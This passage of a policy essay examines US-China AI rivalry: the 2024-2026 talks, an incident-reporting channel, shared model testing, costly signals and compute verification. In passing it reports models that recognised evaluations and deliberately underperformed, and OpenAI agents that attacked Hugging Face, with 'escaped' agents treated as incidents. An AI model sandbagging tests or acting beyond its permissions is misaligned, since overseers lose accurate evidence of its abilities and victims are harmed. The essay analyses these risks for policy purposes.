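In Intelligence Rising, the simulation game described earlier, players who used force before the final stage mostly did so over Taiwan, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that Taiwan usually didn't determine how the game ended. A war between the United States and China would probably start in Taiwan, but there is little evidence so far that AI has made such a war more likely. Signs that Chinese military planners saw Taiwan's chip factories as a reason to act sooner would be better evidence, but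 outsiders are unlikely to see them before a crisis begins.

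## What rivalry does to cooperation, and how wrong beliefs can be corrected

A government that finds foreign AI agents in its computers is less likely to treat them as an attack if it can ask the other side what happened and has some reason to believe the answer. The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in 2024, and in September 2026 they agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Neither has said publicly when it would use the channel, and both have kept adding restrictions on the other's technology.

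### How rivalry gets in the way

Rivalry makes it harder for people in each country to argue for safeguards. The Chinese participant who complained to Samm Sacks in Shanghai about the American plan of July 2025 was describing this problem within China. An adviser in Beijing who proposes limits on Chinese developers has to explain why China should accept them after Washington announced a race for global dominance. Supporters of safety testing in California faced the same question about China in 2024.

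Contact with the other side can also become risky. From 2018 to 2022 the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that also prosecuted scientists for not disclosing Chinese ties. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later. A researcher who remembers this might turn down an invitation to Beijing even though the trip would be legal. Governments also suspend talks to punish each other. China suspended climate talks in August 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

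Companies and governments in a race have more reason to keep their findings secret. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in its model may not want to tell competitors that such an ability is possible. But if it hides the danger, it usually hides its precautions too, and officials abroad may conclude that the developer has taken none.

Even a sincere safety proposal can look like a trick to a rival. In the 1980s the psychologists Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and their colleagues asked people in San Francisco about a plan for deep cuts to both superpowers' nuclear arsenals. When the researchers attributed the plan to Ronald Reagan, 90% thought it was even-handed or favoured the United States. When they attributed the same plan to Mikhail Gorbachev, only 44% did. Psychologists call this reactive devaluation. The Chinese attacks on Amodei's call for a slowdown could be an example,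 but suspicion isn't always a bias. Amodei's plan would have kept China behind, and a government has good reason to ask why its rival likes a proposal.

### Abiri's "mutually assured deregulation"

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, thinks rivalry can also destroy the safeguards countries already have. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* he describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a government gives up oversight of AI in the hope that winning will make it safer. He argues that if every country does this, none keeps its advantage and all face the dangers of poorly tested AI.

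Abiri doubts that deregulation can produce a lasting lead, because AI capabilities spread quickly. He cites evidence that the gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Such percentages are a poor measure of how many months separate the two countries, but the average lag of about seven months is short enough to support his point. A country that abolishes a safety rule to gain a few weeks will still lack that rule after the advantage disappears.

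He also argues that deregulation doesn't reliably speed up innovation, because clear rules give companies and investors more certainty. China's experience partly supports him, because its developers have stayed within months of American developers under much more detailed rules. But those rules mostly concern content, and companies lost months waiting for licences in 2023. A duty to test thoroughly for biological or cyber dangers could delay companies more, and no country has imposed one for long enough to show by how much.

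Abiri's most important claim is that deregulation makes a country less secure. He expects it to give adversaries better tools for information warfare, then to make biological weapons easier to build, and eventually to lead to the release of uncontrollable AI. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows that a country's own AI can harm it, but not that deregulation was the cause. The order Trump revoked in 2025 mainly required companies to report on their safety tests and probably wouldn't have prevented the attack.

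Abiri describes a real pressure on American policy, but the evidence gives least support to the word "mutually" in his title, because rivals have not yet driven each other to keep loosening their rules. After the United States loosened its rules, China tightened its own. It added rules on labelling and AI companions and a policy on agents, largely because the Communist Party wants to control what chatbots say whatever Washington does. Deregulation may spread more easily among allies. In February 2025 the European Commission dropped a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI. Critics blamed this partly on American pressure, though the Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement on the law.

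In a November 2026 article in the Chinese magazine Caixin, Abiri called the new dialogue and incident channel a good first step. He pointed out that incident reports are useful only after something has gone wrong, and he wanted the two governments to turn next to what developers must do before releasing a powerful system.

### The talks, 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI. Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on the chip controls, helped lead the American delegation. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions. The two sides announced no agreement and didn't hold a second round before Biden left office.

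Biden and Xi did better in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment was easy to make, since neither government had said it wanted a machine to decide, and it included no way to verify compliance. But it put both leaders on record, so a later official who proposed automating the decision would have to explain the change.

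Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. After the first meeting, in Beijing in May, they agreed to set up a government dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first session in September, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Bessent called his talks with He on trade and AI "very successful" (CNA, *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*, 2026). The Chinese account in China Daily described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive (*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026).

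The White House published the results of the September summit in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, meet again by November and open a channel for communicating about incidents. It wasn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

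The White House announced that the US and China had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Chinese media kept calling it artificial intelligence. China did welcome its dialogue with the US as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned that the two sides should have no illusions about their differences.

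Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new American rule on rented chips. Trump told NBC that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

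This would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement released after the talks included it. The Chinese government's news agency reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm every strike. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

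It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. United Daily News reported that the two governments had confirmed a meeting for the 27th, apparently of November, and were preparing for it through their trade consultations. Neither government seems to have published any result by early December. The presidents' conversation in Shenzhen could not replace that meeting, because sharing testing methods requires specialists and more time than an afternoon.

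### Why the two governments talked

The Shenzhen meeting went ahead three days after Washington tightened its chip controls, and both leaders still endorsed human control of AI. One explanation is that the two governments can cooperate on AI safety despite their rivalry. The meeting counts against the expectation that every new restriction will end cooperation.

Supporters of an American lead can reply that pressure brought China into talks. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero as saying that China "needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls". A government with that aim has a reason to be agreeable about AI safety. Bessent said that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

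But pressure doesn't explain the timing very well. The United States had been restricting chip exports for 19 months before the Geneva talks, which led to no second round. The May 2026 agreement to set up a dialogue came during a trade truce, four months after Washington loosened its rules on H200 sales. Loosening restrictions may therefore have helped as much as imposing them, although the truce itself followed a trade war in which each side had shown it could hurt the other.

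Shared alarm better explains the incident channel, which the two governments agreed on two months after the attack on Hugging Face. It can't be the whole explanation, because they had decided to start the dialogue before the attack. Most likely, the truce gave officials a place to talk, and they used it to discuss the incidents because those were urgent.

All this shows that rivals can agree to measures that require little sacrifice. Neither country has accepted a limit on its developers or given up a chip control for the sake of AI safety. According to the American broadcaster VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He thinks China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. Jeffrey Prescott, writing for the Carnegie Endowment,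 accuses both governments and the AI industry of choosing "ceremony over action".

The talks also depend heavily on Trump and Xi themselves. According to The Straits Times, Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would be fine while the two of them were in charge. An incident channel should work even when the leaders are on bad terms, because that is when they will need it most.

### How much evidence should change a mind

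Suppose an American official thinks there is a 50% chance that China will show restraint. In the assurance game with the illustrative payoffs used earlier, the official should choose restraint only if that chance is above two-thirds. How much a Chinese action should change the official's estimate depends on how much more likely a restrained China would be to take it than a racing one. The percentages in the table are invented. Because the official starts at even odds, each row's new estimate is its first percentage divided by the sum of its first two.

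| What China does | Chance if it will be restrained | Chance if it will race | New estimate of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that it takes safety seriously | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| Explains in detail how it tests for dangerous abilities | 80% | 30% | 73% |
| Delays a leading model to fix a safety problem | 60% | 10% | 86% |

Almost any government would make the general statement, so it should barely change the official's estimate. The detailed explanation is harder to fake and raises the estimate above two-thirds. The delay raises it further, because a racing state would be very reluctant to lose the time. If China had an obvious reason to delay a model and released it anyway, the estimate should fall to about 31%.

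Better information can also reduce trust. In an honest exchange, American officials might learn that Chinese companies test very little for biological dangers, or Chinese officials might learn how little American law requires. The distrust would be justified, but officials could at least see which problem needed fixing.

### Sharing methods of testing

Sheehan proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce the risks from its own AI for its own security, whatever the other did, and the two would share some of what they learned. American researchers have more experience testing for dangerous abilities, while Chinese officials know more about registering models and writing technical standards. Talks between the two countries would also let each judge how well the other understood a danger, since officials who have worked on a problem can usually answer detailed questions about it.

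One objection to sharing safety techniques is that it helps the rival build better AI. Sheehan accepts that learning how to test for an ability can be close to learning how to build it. A detailed test can also be used to train a model, because a developer can reward the model for passing it. Sheehan would share a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, even with an adversary. This rule is sensible but hard to apply, because nobody can measure the two effects so precisely. Where the details are too risky to share, he suggests that the two sides could discuss their general approach.

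*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) compares possible subjects for cooperation by whether work on them would advance a rival's capabilities, reveal sensitive information or create openings for harm. Verification methods and shared protocols looked more suitable than most other subjects. For example, a protocol for reporting an escaped agent would do little to help someone build a better agent.

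Talks of this kind can also turn into bargaining. Sheehan thinks the United States should walk away if China offers safety measures only in return for chips, because a government that sees safety as a concession won't do the work properly. Bargaining will be hard to avoid while the officials who run the AI dialogue also negotiate about tariffs and soybeans.

### Testing each other's models

Evaluations give better evidence than descriptions of tests. American officials already have some evaluations of Chinese models, since CAISI can download the open-weight ones and test them without permission. Chinese evaluators can't do this with most leading American models, which are closed, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China. Chinese officials therefore have less direct evidence about American safeguards than American officials have about Chinese ones.

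The United States could correct this by letting a Chinese institute test an American model on a server in a third country, such as Singapore, without access to the weights. The testers would see what the model refused to do. They might also discover new ways around its refusals, so the two sides would have to agree to report such flaws to the developer and not publish them.

In a parallel evaluation, each country runs an agreed test on its own models and the two exchange results. This protects secrets better, but either side could test a specially prepared model and use another. A cryptographic hash could partly solve this problem. The developer publishes a short code computed from the tested model's weights, which changes if anyone alters them. An inspector with access to the model in use could then recompute the code and check whether it matches. This wouldn't reveal a second model that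 the developer had never mentioned.

Neither kind of evaluation shows how a model behaves when it doesn't detect that it is being tested. Some models have recognised tests and deliberately performed worse, a risk that China's safety framework warns about. Two governments could therefore exchange accurate results and both be wrong about the danger.

### Reporting incidents

An incident channel needs an agreed threshold, and experts disagree about where to set it. Paul Triolo, the consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent getting unauthorised access to websites or other resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two governments to concentrate on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

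An attack like the one on Hugging Face would qualify under Triolo's threshold but perhaps not under Chan's. A low threshold gives earlier warning, but could produce so many reports that officials stop reading them closely. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separates accidents during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks an incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly. The two governments could combine these ideas by having technical staff exchange routine reports and refer only the most serious cases to senior officials.

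Each government also has to find out what its own companies' models have done. Triolo says both countries would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents to the government. The United States has no such federal rule, and California usually allows companies 15 days to report, which would be far too slow in a crisis. Even a fast rule wouldn't have helped in July 2026 until OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. Victims should therefore be able to use the channel too, by sending the addresses and times of an intrusion and asking whether any company recognises them.

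That would also make lying harder. A government that blamed a deliberate attack on an escaped agent would have to produce records that matched what the victim had seen. It could forge some of them, but a false account with hundreds of details is easier to expose than a general denial. But genuine records also reveal how a company's systems work and where the victim's defences failed. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well the two sides protect such information.

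A crisis channel also works only if both sides answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart. Chinese officials have sometimes refused to talk as a way to show displeasure. A channel run by engineers, with routine messages every week, might be easier to keep open than one that officials save for emergencies.

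### Costly restraint

A government can also try to show restraint by making a sacrifice that a racing state would refuse to make. The political scientist Andrew Kydd set out the theory in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). The sacrifice has to be large enough that an untrustworthy state wouldn't make it, but small enough that a trustworthy one still could.

Such signals are easy to dismiss. In August 1985 the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration called this propaganda, partly because the Soviets had just finished a series of tests, and kept testing. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1987. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that he would cut his armed forces by 500,000 and withdraw tank divisions from Eastern Europe. This was much more convincing, because these changes would make a surprise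 attack on Western Europe harder.

AI has no close equivalent yet. Z.ai made a sacrifice by holding back the weights of GLM-5.3, but that was a company's decision and is weak evidence of what the Chinese government would do. A government could delay a model meant for its own armed forces until outside experts had tested it, or limit the size of a state-run cluster. A rival could use the delay to catch up, so a cautious government would start with a small step and see whether the other side reciprocated.

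Officials can also ruin a concession by explaining it badly. Leaders usually have to defend a concession at home as a clever move, and the rival can hear that defense too. When Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tried to satisfy Americans who opposed the sale by saying on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times reported that Chinese leaders found his remarks insulting and that regulators then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

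### Verifying compute

An agreement to limit large training runs would need some way to check how each country used its chips. Yonadav Shavit described one in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after an earlier language model. It works roughly like this:

1. Governments keep track of advanced chips from the factory onwards, so that they know how many each developer has.
2. Each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model it is training.
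3. The developer keeps a record of its training runs, including the data and intermediate versions of the model.
4. Inspectors take a sample of chips and compare their fingerprints with the developer's record. They can repeat a small part of the training to check that the record is genuine.

Inspectors wouldn't need to examine every chip. Suppose a country has a million chips and uses 10,000 of them, or 1%, for a forbidden training run. If inspectors check 300 chips at random, the chance that they miss every chip used in the run is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so they would catch the violation about 95% of the time. If the run used only 1,000 chips, the same sample would catch it about 26% of the time.

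The calculation works only if the inspectors know about all the chips. American and private estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differed by 600,000 chips, and smuggled chips are not on any list. A country could carry out its forbidden run on undeclared chips. Inspectors would then have to look for the data centre, using satellite photographs, electricity records or reports from whistleblowers.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) identifies six largely independent ways to check compliance, including security features in the chips, separate devices that monitor them, and programmes for whistleblowers. If the methods were fully independent and each had a 40% chance of missing a violation, all six would miss it about 0.4% of the time. But the paper acknowledges that many of the necessary technologies don't exist yet or haven't been thoroughly tested. Limits on compute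 also become less useful as developers find ways to train dangerous models with fewer chips.

Inspection can look like an attack. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that states often fail to agree because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating would also reveal too much about their forces. A similar dispute has already arisen over AI chips. When China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about possible back doors in the H20 chip, it cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. The lawmakers wanted these features to stop smuggling. Chinese officials would be more likely to accept a device that both countries had designed and could take apart, although an expert who can take it apart may also learn how to make it report false information.

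### Promises that depend on the other side's

In a conditional commitment, a state promises to do something as long as its rival does the same. The trade truce already works this way, since the United States keeps its affiliates rule suspended while China keeps its October 2025 controls suspended. Each side can easily see whether the other has complied, because both must publish a notice to change their rules. A promise to test every frontier model before release would be much harder to check, especially for models that a company or army used only internally.

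People who distrust China object that it would sign such an agreement and cheat, as the Soviet Union did on biological weapons. The best protection is to begin with promises that do little harm if the other side breaks them. If the United States tested each new model for three extra weeks and China didn't, the Americans would lose about a tenth of a seven-month lead. If they stopped training frontier models for two years, they could lose all of it.

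In the assurance game, a smaller commitment can make restraint worthwhile at a lower level of trust. A state that trusted a racing rival got 0 in the original example. If a smaller commitment raises that payoff to 1.5 and leaves the others unchanged, restraint is worth 4p + 1.5(1 − p), compared with p + 2 for racing. Restraint is then the better choice whenever p, the probability that the rival also shows restraint, is above one-third, instead of two-thirds. An official who saw only a 40% chance of Chinese restraint could therefore accept such a commitment.

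Small commitments also have smaller benefits, and three weeks of testing won't make an uncontrollable system safe. Small commitments can still help if each government learns from them how to check what the other has done before the two try anything larger. Sheehan would treat a binding agreement as a bonus and rely for now on what each country does for its own reasons, though he admits this might not be enough if the technology becomes much more dangerous.
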